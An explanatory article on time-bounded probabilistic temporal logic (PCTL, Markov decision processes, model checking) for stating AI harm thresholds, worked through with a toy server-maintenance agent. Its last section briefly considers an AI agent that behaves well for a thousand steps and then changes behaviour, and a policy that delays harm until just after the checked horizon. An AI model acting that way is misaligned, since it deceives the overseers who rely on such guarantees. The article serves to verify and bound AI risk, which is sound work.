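# Time-bounded probabilistic temporal logic for AI harm thresholds

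## Harm states, horizons and probability bounds

A harm threshold is an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm within a specified time. Time-bounded probabilistic temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such limits as formulas. A computer program can then check whether a mathematical model of the system meets the limit. Computer scientists developed these languages in the 1990s, mainly to analyze the reliability and performance of computer networks, and engineers have since applied them to airbags, pacemakers, satellites and robots.

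Safety regulators already use limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The unit of time is an essential part of each limit. On a ten-hour flight, a limit of one in a billion per hour allows about ten times as much risk as a limit of one in a billion per flight.

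In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had no clear limits of this form. Companies that had set thresholds based them on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues partly defend this practice, arguing that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to decide where to set capability thresholds. Writing a risk threshold as a formula requires specifying what the estimates are about, though it does not make them more reliable.

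Take the sentence "the probability of reaching a harm state within T steps is at most p". Nobody can call it true or false without five ingredients: a model of the system and its surroundings, a label that marks some of the model's states as harm, a starting state, a horizon T and a bound p. In the usual notation the sentence becomes

P≤p [ F≤T harm ]

where P stands for "the probability that" and F for "at some point in the future". Only the label, the horizon and the bound appear in the formula. The model and the starting state stay outside it, so the same formula can be true of one model and false of another, and a reader who sees the formula alone has seen only part of the claim.

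### The model

The simplest kind of model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, and the system is in exactly one of them at any time. At each step, the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table with one row per state can represent the whole chain. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible next states, which add up to 1.

Because the probabilities depend only on the present state, the state has to include anything in the past that affects the future. For example, if a machine that has run with a fault for three steps is more likely to break down than one whose fault is new, the modeller must split the "faulty" state into several, according to how long the fault has lasted.

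A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. At each step, an action is chosen and the next state is then drawn at random using that action's probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state. Because the model assigns no probabilities to the choices themselves, they can represent more than deliberate decisions. According to *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues), a choice can stand for a controller's options, the behaviour of an unknown environment, or a part of the system too complex to model in detail. In a model of an AI agent, choices could represent the agent's own options and also the behaviour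 of a user or attacker to which nobody can assign probabilities.

All the calculations below use the example of an AI agent that maintains a server cluster, a group of computers that together provide a service. The model has three states. In Normal, everything works. In Degraded, some machines have failed but the service still runs. Harm is an outage with irreversible damage, such as the permanent loss of customers' data. In Normal, the agent can do maintenance carefully or quickly, and in Degraded, it can stop to recover the failed machines or continue its work. The probabilities are invented round numbers, so the calculations can be done by hand.

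| State | Action | Next state Normal | Next state Degraded | Next state Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | careful | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Normal | fast | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Degraded | recover | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | press on | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Harm | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Degraded, pressing on resolves the situation in one step, either with harm or without it. Recovery has a smaller chance of causing harm on each attempt, but it can leave the cluster in Degraded, where the agent has to act again and risk harm again.

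A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The model checking literature also calls it a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary, though "adversary" need not imply hostility. The standard policy in the example is to choose "careful" in Normal and "recover" in Degraded. It is memoryless because each choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic because no choice is random. The example has four memoryless deterministic policies, since Normal and Degraded each offer two actions. It has infinitely many others, because a policy may also choose at random or depend on the history.

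Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain. For the standard policy, this chain keeps the rows for "careful", "recover" and Harm and drops the other two. Suppose instead that the policy uses memory, with the agent working fast until the cluster first degrades and carefully from then on. "Normal" alone then no longer determines the probabilities of the next step, so the three states cannot form a Markov chain. Forejt and colleagues handle the general case by treating each complete history as a state, which gives infinitely many states. When a policy needs only limited memory, a finite chain is enough. Here its states would be the old ones, each paired with whether the cluster has ever degraded.

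### The probability of a path

A path is one possible course of events, a sequence of states in which every move has a probability above zero. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(s₀ s₁ … sₙ) = P(s₀, s₁) × P(s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The starting state contributes no factor, because the system is there with certainty.

Suppose that the agent follows the standard policy, that the cluster starts in Normal, and that it stays in Normal for one step, degrades in the next and comes to harm in the third. The path is Normal, Normal, Degraded, Harm. Careful work keeps the cluster in Normal with probability 0.99. At the next step careful work degrades it after all, with probability 0.01. The attempt at recovery then ends in harm with probability 0.02. The product is

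0.99 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000198

or about one in five thousand. This is the probability of harm by one particular route. The cluster could also degrade at the very first step, or linger in Degraded before the damage occurs, and the probability of harm within three steps is the sum over all such routes. Adding them is legitimate because no single course of events can follow two different routes to its first harm.

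### The label, the starting state, the horizon and the bound

A label is a tag that the modeller attaches to states. In the example, the state Harm has the label "harm" and the other two do not. In a larger model, thousands of states may have the label, and a condition on the model's variables can be used instead. PRISM's *Property specification*, a manual page for a widely used model-checking program, includes the formula P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ], which is true if the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units is below 0.1. The bad outcome here is any state in which the error counter is above five.

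Deciding which states count as harm is harder than labelling them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that "harm" is a vague predicate, with borderline cases in which people disagree on whether anyone has come to harm. They suggest that a simpler proxy can stand in for it in many cases. Permanent data loss is such a proxy in the server example but, like proxies generally, it can miss some harms. If an hour of slow service delays treatment in a hospital, the model remains in the Degraded state, which does not count as harm.

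The label also has to specify the severity of the harm. Safety standards treat risk as a combination of probability and severity, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the definition to that effect in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. The formula bounds only probability, so a regulator who tolerates short outages more readily than deaths needs two labels and two formulas, each with its own bound. This fits existing practice well enough, since Koessler and colleagues report that most risk thresholds consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity.

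In this example and wherever a harm state appears below, the system never leaves that state once it has entered it. The last row of the table shows this as a transition from Harm to itself with probability 1. Kwiatkowska and Parker do the same in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* for every state in which a process ends. This makes the mathematics easier because "the cluster has reached Harm by step T" and "the cluster is in Harm at step T" become the same event. However, the model covers only the first harm. A cluster that is damaged, returns to service and is damaged again would need a different model.

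A formula of this type is true or false at a particular state, so the starting state matters. The cluster starts in Normal unless the text specifies otherwise. Degraded is one step from harm, so a bound that holds in Normal may well fail in Degraded.

The horizon T counts steps. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that a step in a Markov chain has no duration. The modeller therefore has to assign one before writing a threshold per flight-hour or per plant-year as a step-bounded formula. A horizon of 60 steps is an hour if the maintenance agent acts once a minute, but two months if it acts once a day. In continuous-time models, the tools treat T as elapsed time instead, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains.

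In the server example, a bound on the probability of harm is useful only if it has a horizon. Both actions in Normal carry some chance of degradation, both actions in Degraded carry some chance of harm, and no action leads out of Harm. Given unlimited time, the cluster therefore reaches Harm with probability 1 under every policy, so the only bound that holds without a horizon is p = 1, which rules nothing out. Much real equipment will also fail if it runs for long enough, so a useful limit on its probability of failure has to cover a fixed period.

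Someone has to choose the bound p, a number between 0 and 1, because neither the model nor the logic determines it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate source of such numbers, while Dalrymple and colleagues think they should ideally come from collective deliberation. If the model is an MDP with no fixed policy, PRISM counts the formula as true only when the bound holds under every policy, which is a far stronger claim than that it holds under the standard policy.

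### Temporal logic and model checking

Temporal logic extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators for change over time, including F ("sometime"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). A classical safety property has the form "nothing bad happens", or "always not bad", and must hold on every path. The server cluster violates it because at least one path leads to Harm, and so does almost any system that involves chance. Probabilistic temporal logics instead place a bound on the total probability of the paths that satisfy a property. The two most relevant here are PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), whose time bounds count steps in Markov chains and MDPs, and CSL (continuous stochastic logic), whose time bounds measure clock time.

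Model checking automatically decides whether a formula holds in a given state of a given model. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed it in the early 1980s. Earlier methods required a person to prove a program correct, and Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall in *Turing Lecture* that this was tedious and scaled badly to large programs. A model checker instead searches the model's states systematically. A probabilistic model checker also computes how likely the relevant paths are, and can report that probability as well as a yes or no. Kwiatkowska and Parker consider its exhaustive analysis its main advantage over simulation. The difference is largest for rare events. Simulating the server cluster would take about five thousand runs, on average, to produce the three-step path above once, whereas a model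 checker includes that path from the start.

Checking a harm bound is thus a fairly ordinary use of the technique. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe how engineers use the technique to assess safety integrity levels, the classes of acceptable failure probability or failure rate that many technical standards are based on. In one early study, engineers checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards and traced the causes of the violations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the formulas in such work are typically simple, but checking them can still take a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low or the system has many components.

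Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI seek quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "world model" for the mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which in the server example is the table of probabilities. The "safety specification" describes which effects are acceptable, and in the example it is the formula with its bound. The "verifier" is the procedure that produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and here it is a model checker.

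## PCTL: a probability bound on harm within a number of steps

Around 1990, the computer scientists Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson, working in Sweden, wanted a language for soft deadlines. A system must always meet a hard deadline, but it may miss a soft one if it does so rarely enough. In their example, a service must follow a request within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. No stronger guarantee is realistic on a line that sometimes loses messages, because the line may lose the same message several times in a row.

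Hansson and Jonsson based PCTL, published in 1994, on CTL (computation tree logic), by Emerson, Clarke and Sistla. A CTL formula can state that all paths from a state have some property, or that at least one path has it. Neither is much use for unreliable systems. "Every request leads to service" is false if a single path loses the message forever, and "some path leads to service" is true of nearly any system. CTL also has no measure of time, so "eventually" may mean after a million steps. PCTL replaces "all paths" and "some path" with a bound on the probability of the paths, and adds a number of steps to the until operator. Probabilistic model checking began before PCTL. Kwiatkowska and Parker date its first algorithms to the 1980s and report that these dealt at first with properties that hold with probability 0 or 1.

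"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than "on all paths". In the server cluster, one path stays in Normal forever, so the CTL claim that every path eventually reaches Harm is false. But the paths that avoid harm forever have a total probability of zero, so the PCTL formula P≥1 [ F harm ] is true.

### The grammar and the bounded until

PCTL has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false in a state, and path formulas are true or false of a path. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives a grammar that amounts to the following, where Φ stands for any state formula, φ for any path formula and a for any label:

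Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p [ φ ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤T Φ

The vertical bars separate alternatives, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⋈ stands for any of <, ≤, ≥ and >. A state formula can be a label, a combination of smaller state formulas, or a probability bound on a path formula. Path formulas appear only inside the P operator. Some paths from the state Normal reach harm within three steps and others do not, so "harm within three steps" has no truth value in Normal. It becomes a claim about Normal only when it is placed inside P with a bound. Because a probability bound is a state formula, formulas can be nested, with one bound inside another.

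The bounded until, A U≤T B, is the most important operator for harm thresholds. A path s₀ s₁ s₂ … satisfies it if, for some k from 0 to T, B is true in sₖ and A is true in every state before sₖ. The states after sₖ don't matter. Since k may be 0, a path that starts in a state where B is true satisfies the formula whatever A is. A horizon of three steps covers four states, including the starting state.

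### Writing the harm threshold

If A is simply "true", the until places no condition on the states before B. This special case is bounded reachability:

F≤T harm = true U≤T harm

With a bound around it, it becomes the harm threshold P≤p [ F≤T harm ]. Kfoury (2018), in *Probabilistic Computation-Tree Logic (PCTL)*, a lecture handout, has a nearly identical formula among its examples, P≤0.001 [ F≤50 error ], for a probability of at most one in a thousand that an error occurs within 50 steps. The handout pairs it with an equivalent formula about the absence of errors. For harm, the pair is

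P≤p [ F≤T harm ] and P≥1−p [ G≤T ¬harm ]

where G≤T means "in every state up to and including step T". Each path either reaches harm within T steps or avoids it throughout, so the probabilities of the two events add up to 1. If one is at most p, the other is at least 1 − p. An engineer who prefers to specify 99.9% reliability and a regulator who prefers to cap risk at 0.1% can therefore use the same calculation.

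The formula ¬P≤p [ F≤T harm ] negates the whole bound, so it is true exactly when the risk of harm within T steps is above p. PCTL's grammar allows ¬ in front of a state formula, such as this bound, but not directly in front of a path formula. This is why Kfoury defines G≤T by changing the bound from p to 1 − p.

A condition before the until narrows the harm that counts. Suppose that some states carry the label "alerted", meaning that a human operator has received an alarm. The formula

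P≤p [ ¬alerted U≤T harm ]

limits the probability that harm occurs within T steps without any earlier alert. Harm after an alert does not count at all, even if the alert came one step before the damage and left no time to intervene. The formula therefore complements the plain threshold and cannot replace it.

The similar-looking formula P≥1−p [ ¬harm U≤T alerted ] instead requires that, with probability at least 1−p, an alert arrives within T steps and before any harm. A run of T steps with no trouble, and so no alert, counts against the cluster. For small p, a very reliable cluster would fail the requirement because it raises too few alerts.

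### The recursion over remaining steps

A model checker evaluates a formula by finding the set of states in which each part is true, starting with the smallest parts. For P≤0.001 [ F≤3 harm ], it starts with the label "harm", which is true only in the state Harm. It then computes, for every state, the probability of reaching Harm within three steps, and keeps the states where that probability is at most 0.001. Finally, it checks whether the starting state is among them.

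The probability comes from a recursion over the number of steps that remain. Katoen states it for the general until, A U≤k B. The probability from a state s is

- 1 if B is true in s;
- 0 if neither A nor B is true in s;
- 0 if B is not true in s and no steps remain (k = 0);
- otherwise, the average of the probabilities with k − 1 steps remaining, over the possible next states, each weighted by the probability of moving there.

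In a Markov chain, what remains after one move is the same problem from a new state with one step fewer.

For the server cluster under the standard policy (careful in Normal, recover in Degraded), let N(k) be the probability of harm within k steps from Normal, and D(k) the same from Degraded. From Harm the probability is always 1. The rows of the transition table give

N(k) = 0.99 × N(k−1) + 0.01 × D(k−1)

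D(k) = 0.90 × N(k−1) + 0.08 × D(k−1) + 0.02

The term 0.02 is the probability of moving from Degraded directly to Harm, multiplied by 1. With no steps left, N(0) = D(0) = 0. One step gives N(1) = 0, since no single move leads from Normal to Harm, and D(1) = 0.02. Two steps give

N(2) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

D(2) = 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.0216

and three steps give

N(3) = 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.0216 = 0.000414

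D(3) = 0.90 × 0.0002 + 0.08 × 0.0216 + 0.02 = 0.021908

With a bound of 0.001 and a horizon of three steps, the formula is true in Normal and false in Degraded. A different policy would change the rows and therefore the results.

For the version with an alert, suppose that each time the cluster drops from Normal to Degraded, an alarm alerts the operator with probability 0.9, and that if it fails to go off it stays silent for the rest of that episode. The model then needs two Degraded states, one labelled "alerted" and one not. The alerted state satisfies neither ¬alerted nor harm, so its probability is 0 by the second line of the recursion. Of the 0.01 chance of degrading, only 0.001 now leads to a state from which harm still counts. The probability of unannounced harm within three steps from Normal is 0.0000414, exactly a tenth of the earlier figure, because three steps allow only one drop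 into Degraded and one drop in ten is unannounced.

### The cost of a long horizon

Katoen writes the recursion as repeated multiplication of a matrix by a vector. The matrix is the transition table, except that states with a fixed answer of 0 or 1 lead only to themselves. The vector begins with a 1 for each B-state and a 0 for every other state, and after T multiplications it holds the answer for every state. Each multiplication uses every non-zero entry of the table once. The server cluster has six such entries under the standard policy, so each step takes six products. For any model, the total number of products is roughly the horizon times the number of possible moves.

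This makes the computation time proportional to the value of T. Changing T from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds three digits to the formula and multiplies the computation time by a thousand. Katoen remarks that step bounds are small in practice. This is fair for communication protocols, where a few dozen rounds are enough, but a threshold for a machine that acts once a second for a year covers more than 31 million steps.

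Katoen considers repeated squaring of the matrix inefficient because it causes "fill-in", meaning that zero entries become non-zero. Squaring the matrix gives the two-step probabilities, squaring the result gives the four-step probabilities, and about ten squarings cover a thousand steps. But large models are manageable mainly because each state has few possible next states, so nearly all the entries in the matrix are zero and the program need not store them. The squared matrix has a non-zero entry wherever two moves suffice to get from one state to another, and each further squaring adds more. In the server cluster, for example, the entry from Normal to Harm is 0 in the one-step matrix and 0.0002 in the two-step matrix. For a model with a million states and ten possible moves from each, the original matrix has ten million non-zero entries, while a filled one could have a trillion.

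Searching the model's graph first can save some computation. If no sequence of moves leads from a state to harm, the state's probability of harm is 0 for every horizon, and the program can leave it out of the multiplications. There is no similar shortcut for states from which harm is certain in the long run, because their probability of harm within a fixed number of steps can be less than 1. For Normal, for example, the probability within three steps is only 0.000414.

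According to Katoen, the time needed to check any PCTL formula grows linearly with the formula's length and its largest step bound, and polynomially with the size of the model. In practice, model size tends to be the greater obstacle, because each new component can multiply the number of states.

### How the horizon and the bound act

The horizon and the bound both make a threshold stricter or looser. The horizon sets how many times the recursion runs, so it affects the computed probability. The model checker uses the bound only after the recursion, to compare it with that probability.

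The standard policy gives the following probabilities of harm for a range of horizons, with values from T = 10 onwards rounded.

| Horizon T | From Normal | From Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0216 |
| 3 | 0.000414 | 0.021908 |
| 10 | 0.00192 | 0.0234 |
| 50 | 0.0105 | 0.0318 |
| 100 | 0.0211 | 0.0421 |
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.211 |

Neither column decreases as T grows, because any path that reaches harm within T steps has also reached it within T + 1. So a bound that holds at one horizon also holds at every shorter one, and once it fails, it keeps failing as the horizon grows. Starting from Normal, the cluster meets the bound p = 0.001 at T = 5, where the probability of harm is about 0.00084, but not at T = 6, where it is about 0.00106. The longest horizon at which a bound still holds, here T = 5, is an example of a quantile. The cluster's probability of harm within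 50 steps is about ten times the one in a thousand that Kfoury's requirement allows.

In the first row, T = 1, but harm takes at least two moves from Normal, so the formula is true even for p = 0. Anyone free to choose the horizon can therefore choose one short enough for the cluster to meet the strictest possible bound. This is harder to notice in a larger model, where the shortest route to harm may be dozens of moves long and a horizon just below that length would still look reasonable.

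The rows also show that the starting state matters less as the number of steps grows. At three steps, the risk from Degraded is more than fifty times the risk from Normal, but at a thousand steps it is only about 9% higher, because by then a cluster that started in Normal has probably degraded several times. The risk from Normal grows almost linearly at first, by about 0.000215 per step. At that rate it would reach 0.215 after a thousand steps. The actual figure, 0.193, is lower because a cluster that has already come to harm is not counted again.

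### Asking for the probability itself

The recursion produces a number, and the comparison with p reduces it to yes or no. PRISM can return the number instead if the user replaces the bound with "=?":

P=? [ F≤T harm ]

This takes no extra computation, and it shows the margin. With a bound of 0.001, the answer is "true" at both T = 3 and T = 5, although the cluster uses about 41% of the permitted risk at T = 3 and 84% at T = 5. The margin matters a great deal when the transition probabilities are estimates, because a small error in one of them could turn a narrow pass into a failure.

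With the number, people can also postpone choosing p, or disagree about it, without repeating the analysis. Kwiatkowska and Parker recommend plotting such values while varying a parameter of the model or the property. A plot against T shows how risk accumulates, as the table above does. Varying the 0.02 chance of harm in Degraded would show how much a safer recovery procedure would lower the probability of harm.

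PRISM also accepts arithmetic on these results. Dividing the probability of unannounced harm by the probability of any harm gives the share of harmful outcomes in which nobody received a warning. In the alarm example at T = 3, that share is one tenth. Only the outermost operator can have the "=?" form. A bound inside another formula must be a yes-or-no condition, because the model checker has to compute which states satisfy it.

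According to its manual, PRISM accepts time intervals, such as F[4,10] harm for "harm at some time between steps 4 and 10", but these can mislead when harm is permanent. In the server model, the formula is true even of a path that reached Harm at step 2, because that path is still in Harm at step 4. The probability that harm first occurs between steps 4 and 10 is P=? [ F≤10 harm ] minus P=? [ F≤3 harm ], or about 0.0015 starting from Normal.

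### Without a horizon

If the horizon is dropped, the recursion has no last step to start from. The unknown probabilities appear on both sides, and the model checker has to solve a system of linear equations. For the cluster, with N and D for the probabilities that harm ever occurs, the equations are

N = 0.99 × N + 0.01 × D

D = 0.90 × N + 0.08 × D + 0.02

The first equation gives N = D, and the second then gives N = D = 1, as expected for a cluster that is certain to reach Harm eventually. The bounded probabilities approach this limit from below as T grows, so an upper bound that holds without a horizon also holds for every finite horizon.

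Before solving such equations, the model checker searches the graph for states where the probability of harm is exactly 0 or 1. According to Katoen, this leaves fewer unknowns, avoids rounding errors for these states, and ensures that the equations have only one solution. Without the search, a harmless state that leads only back to itself would contribute the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. With it, the model checker finds that harm is unreachable from that state and sets x to 0. In the server cluster, the search alone shows that harm is certain.

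Some conditions remain informative without a horizon. In the alarm example, harm is certain eventually, but the probability that it happens before the first alert is about 0.0024 from Normal. This probability is low because an alert almost always comes first, and harm after that is not counted. A report that gave only this figure would be correct but would badly misrepresent the cluster.

### Safety properties of probabilistic systems

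Classical safety properties have the form "nothing bad happens". Technically, a property is a safety property if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, a path that reaches Harm does so at a specific step. A liveness property, such as "the service eventually arrives", is different because no finite wait can refute it.

A probability bound concerns all the paths at once, so this definition does not directly apply to it. Katoen, Song and Zhang extended the definition to Markov chains in *Probably Safe or Live* (2014). They unfold the chain into an infinite tree, with the starting state at the root, a branch for each possible move and a probability on each branch. A property is a set of such trees. It is a safety property if, for every tree that lacks it, the tree's levels down to some finite depth are enough to rule the property out.

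For bounds without a horizon, the choice between ≤ and < determines whether the formula is a safety property. P≤0.5 [ F harm ] is one. The cluster violates it, and we can prove this from about the first 3,300 levels of its tree, because by then the paths that have reached harm have a total probability above 0.5. P<1 [ F harm ], which means that the cluster has some chance of never reaching harm, is not a safety property. It is also false of the cluster, but at every finite depth the probability of harm so far is still below 1, and a different continuation could keep it there.

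The PCTL grammar of Katoen and colleagues has no step bounds, but their definition of a safety property can still be applied to a formula that has one. Whether P≤p [ F≤T harm ] is true depends only on the first T moves. If the formula is false, the tree cut off after T moves already contains every path that reaches harm in that time, and no continuation can reduce the probability of those paths. The formula is therefore a safety property, and so is its version with <.

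The same argument works for ≥. Hansson and Jonsson's soft deadline, service within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%, is a safety property because of its time limit. Without the limit it would be a liveness property. Even P≥0.5 [ F≤T harm ], which requires at least a 50% probability of harm within T steps, is a safety property in the technical sense, because the classification depends on how a violation can be demonstrated, not on whether the property is desirable.

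Katoen and colleagues prove that safety properties are exactly those whose violations always have a finite counterexample. For an upper bound on harm, this can take the form of a finite list of paths with a total probability above p. From Normal, three paths lead to harm within three steps:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Normal, Degraded, Harm | 0.0002 |
| Normal, Normal, Degraded, Harm | 0.000198 |
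| Normal, Degraded, Degraded, Harm | 0.000016 |

The probabilities of the three paths add up to 0.000414, which matches the result of the recursion. The two most likely paths total 0.000398, so they are a sufficient counterexample to a bound of 0.0003, but a bound of 0.0004 requires all three. An engineer can use such a list to see where the risk comes from. Here, nearly all of it comes from recovery attempts that fail immediately rather than from longer ones.

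The evidence against a bound is therefore a set of paths with their probabilities. One run of the real cluster that ended in harm after three steps would not refute a bound of 0.001, because the bound allows for such runs. Many runs can provide statistical evidence, and a horizon makes them practical to collect because each run can stop after T steps. Katoen and colleagues note that statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs, is limited to safety properties for similar reasons.

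## The highest harm probability over all policies

Hansson and Jonsson defined PCTL for Markov chains, in which each state has a single probability of reaching harm within T steps. In an MDP that probability depends on the policy, so P≤p [ F≤T harm ] is neither true nor false until we specify which policies it covers. In 1995, Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended PCTL to models that combine probability with nondeterministic choice. They kept the formulas but interpreted this one to mean that the probability of harm within T steps is at most p under every policy.

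A model checker only needs to compute the maximum harm probability, Pmax, which is the highest probability of harm under any policy. All policies stay within the bound exactly when Pmax does, so the checker does not have to try them one at a time, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many. PRISM computes Pmax with the query Pmax=? [ F≤T harm ].

A lower bound must also hold under every policy, so it depends on the minimum probability, Pmin. Suppose an operator wants a degraded cluster to return to Normal in one step with probability at least 0.9. The cluster does so with probability 0.90 under recovery and 0.95 under pressing on. The minimum is 0.90, so the requirement just holds. With a bound of 0.92 it would fail, even though pressing on, one of the two actions, satisfies it.

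The two ways of writing a harm threshold, P≤p [ F≤T harm ] and P≥1−p [ G≤T ¬harm ], are still true in the same states, because the lowest probability of avoiding harm for T steps is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching harm within T steps.

Negation works differently in an MDP than in a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, ¬P≤p [ F≤T harm ] and P>p [ F≤T harm ] both mean that the risk is above p. In an MDP, the first means that some policy has a risk above p, and the second means that every policy does. Forejt and colleagues use this to check whether a suitable policy exists, since ¬P<p [ φ ] is true if at least one policy satisfies φ with a probability of p or more. In the lecture slides *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*, Jansen marks the difference in the formula with A for "all strategies" and E for "some strategy", and notes that the A is often left implicit.

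### The recursion with a maximum

In a Markov chain, the recursion averages the probabilities of harm over the possible next states. In an MDP, the model checker computes one such average for each available action and keeps the largest. For a state s with k steps remaining, the rule is

- Pmax(s, k) = 1 if s is a harm state;
- Pmax(s, k) = 0 if s is not a harm state and k = 0;
- otherwise, Pmax(s, k) = the maximum, over the actions a available in s, of the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × Pmax(s′, k−1).

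For the server cluster, let Nmax(k) and Dmax(k) be the values for Normal and Degraded. With one step left, no action leads from Normal to Harm. From Degraded, recovery leads there with probability 0.02 and pressing on with probability 0.05:

Nmax(1) = 0

Dmax(1) = max(0.02, 0.05) = 0.05

With two steps left, the choice in Normal is between careful and fast maintenance, and the choice in Degraded is again between recovering and pressing on:

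Nmax(2) = max(0.01 × 0.05, 0.05 × 0.05) = max(0.0005, 0.0025) = 0.0025

Dmax(2) = max(0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02, 0.05) = max(0.024, 0.05) = 0.05

With three steps left, Normal has the value

Nmax(3) = max(0.99 × 0.0025 + 0.01 × 0.05, 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.05) = max(0.002975, 0.004875) = 0.004875

The standard policy gave 0.000414, so the worst case is almost twelve times as high. A bound of 0.001 at T = 3 holds for the standard policy but fails for the MDP. The maximizing actions form the worst policy, which is to work fast in Normal and press on in Degraded.

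The other two memoryless deterministic policies lie in between. The probabilities of harm within three steps from Normal are:

| | Recover in Degraded | Press on in Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Careful in Normal | 0.000414 | 0.000995 |
| Fast in Normal | 0.00203 | 0.004875 |

Taking the minimum over actions in the recursion, instead of the maximum, gives 0.000414. This equals the probability under the standard policy, which is the safest policy in this model. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) defines the "danger" of a state as the minimum probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from it. This is the risk that remains even if the agent always takes the safest action.

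If p is at least Pmax, every policy meets the bound. If p is below Pmin, no policy does, and only a change to the system can help. If p is at least Pmin but below Pmax, whether the bound is met depends on the policy. For the cluster in Normal with T = 3, a bound of 0.001 falls in this middle range. In Degraded, Pmin is 0.021908, so no policy can meet the same bound.

The range between them is wide at longer horizons too:

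| Horizon T | Pmin from Normal | Pmax from Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000414 | 0.004875 |
| 10 | 0.00192 | 0.0214 |
| 50 | 0.0105 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.0211 | 0.211 |
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.908 |

Under the worst policy, the probability of harm stays within the 0.001 bound only at T = 1, when harm cannot yet occur. Under the standard policy, it stays within the bound up to T = 5.

Taking the maximum adds little computation. The cluster's table has ten non-zero entries across all actions, compared with six under the standard policy, so each step takes ten multiplications and two comparisons.

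### A worst policy that depends on the steps left

In the server cluster, the same two actions are the worst at every horizon, but in other models the worst action changes as the deadline approaches. For example, a state S might have two actions. Action a leads to harm at the next step with probability 0.1 and to permanent safety otherwise. Action b causes no harm at the next step, but leads to harm one step later with probability 0.3 and to permanent safety otherwise.

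| Steps left in S | Harm with a | Harm with b | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | a |
| 2 or more | 0.1 | 0.3 | b |

If the system can arrive in S at different times, the worst policy has to take account of the time. Add a waiting state W, from which the system moves to S with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays. From W with a horizon of three steps, it reaches S with two steps left with probability 0.5, and with one step left with probability 0.25. Choosing b in the first case and a in the second gives a harm probability of

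0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175

A policy that always chooses b reaches 0.15, and one that always chooses a reaches 0.075. Mixing the two at random in fixed proportions gives a value in between. A program that tried only memoryless policies would therefore accept a bound of 0.16, which the time-dependent policy violates. Jansen reproduces a similar published example in which a state can recur with a single step left. The maximum there is 5/16, but both memoryless deterministic policies reach only 1/4.

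The recursion handles this by choosing an action separately for each number of remaining steps. Jansen proves by induction that a policy needs no other information about the past. With no steps left, the choice makes no difference. If the best choices with n steps left are known for every state, the best action with n + 1 steps left is the one that gives the highest average of the resulting probabilities over the possible next states. That average does not depend on how the system reached its present state. Forejt and colleagues note that without a horizon, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the maximum.

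Pmax does not count harm that occurs after the horizon. In the example, with a horizon of one step, Pmax in S is 0.1, although action b would cause harm with probability 0.3 just after the horizon ends. A policy that delays all its harm until step T + 1 has a harm probability of zero under the formula.

### Pmax as a certificate for an uninspected policy

Suppose a company deploys a neural network as the maintenance agent and nobody can predict what it will do in a given state. If a model checker has found that Pmax is at most p, there is a good argument that the bound also applies to this network. Forejt and colleagues define a policy as any function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action available in the current state. The definition does not restrict how the function arose, how complicated it is or what purpose it serves.

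Pmax therefore covers a network trained by reinforcement learning, whether or not the training went well. It also covers policies that choose at random, because the average harm probability over several actions is never higher than that of the most harmful one. Policies with memory are included too. An agent that works faultlessly for a thousand steps and then changes its behaviour is following one history-dependent rule from the start. So is an agent that keeps learning while it operates, provided that its updates depend only on what has happened in the model and on its own random numbers. Hostile policies are covered by definition, since Pmax is the harm probability under the most harmful policy available.

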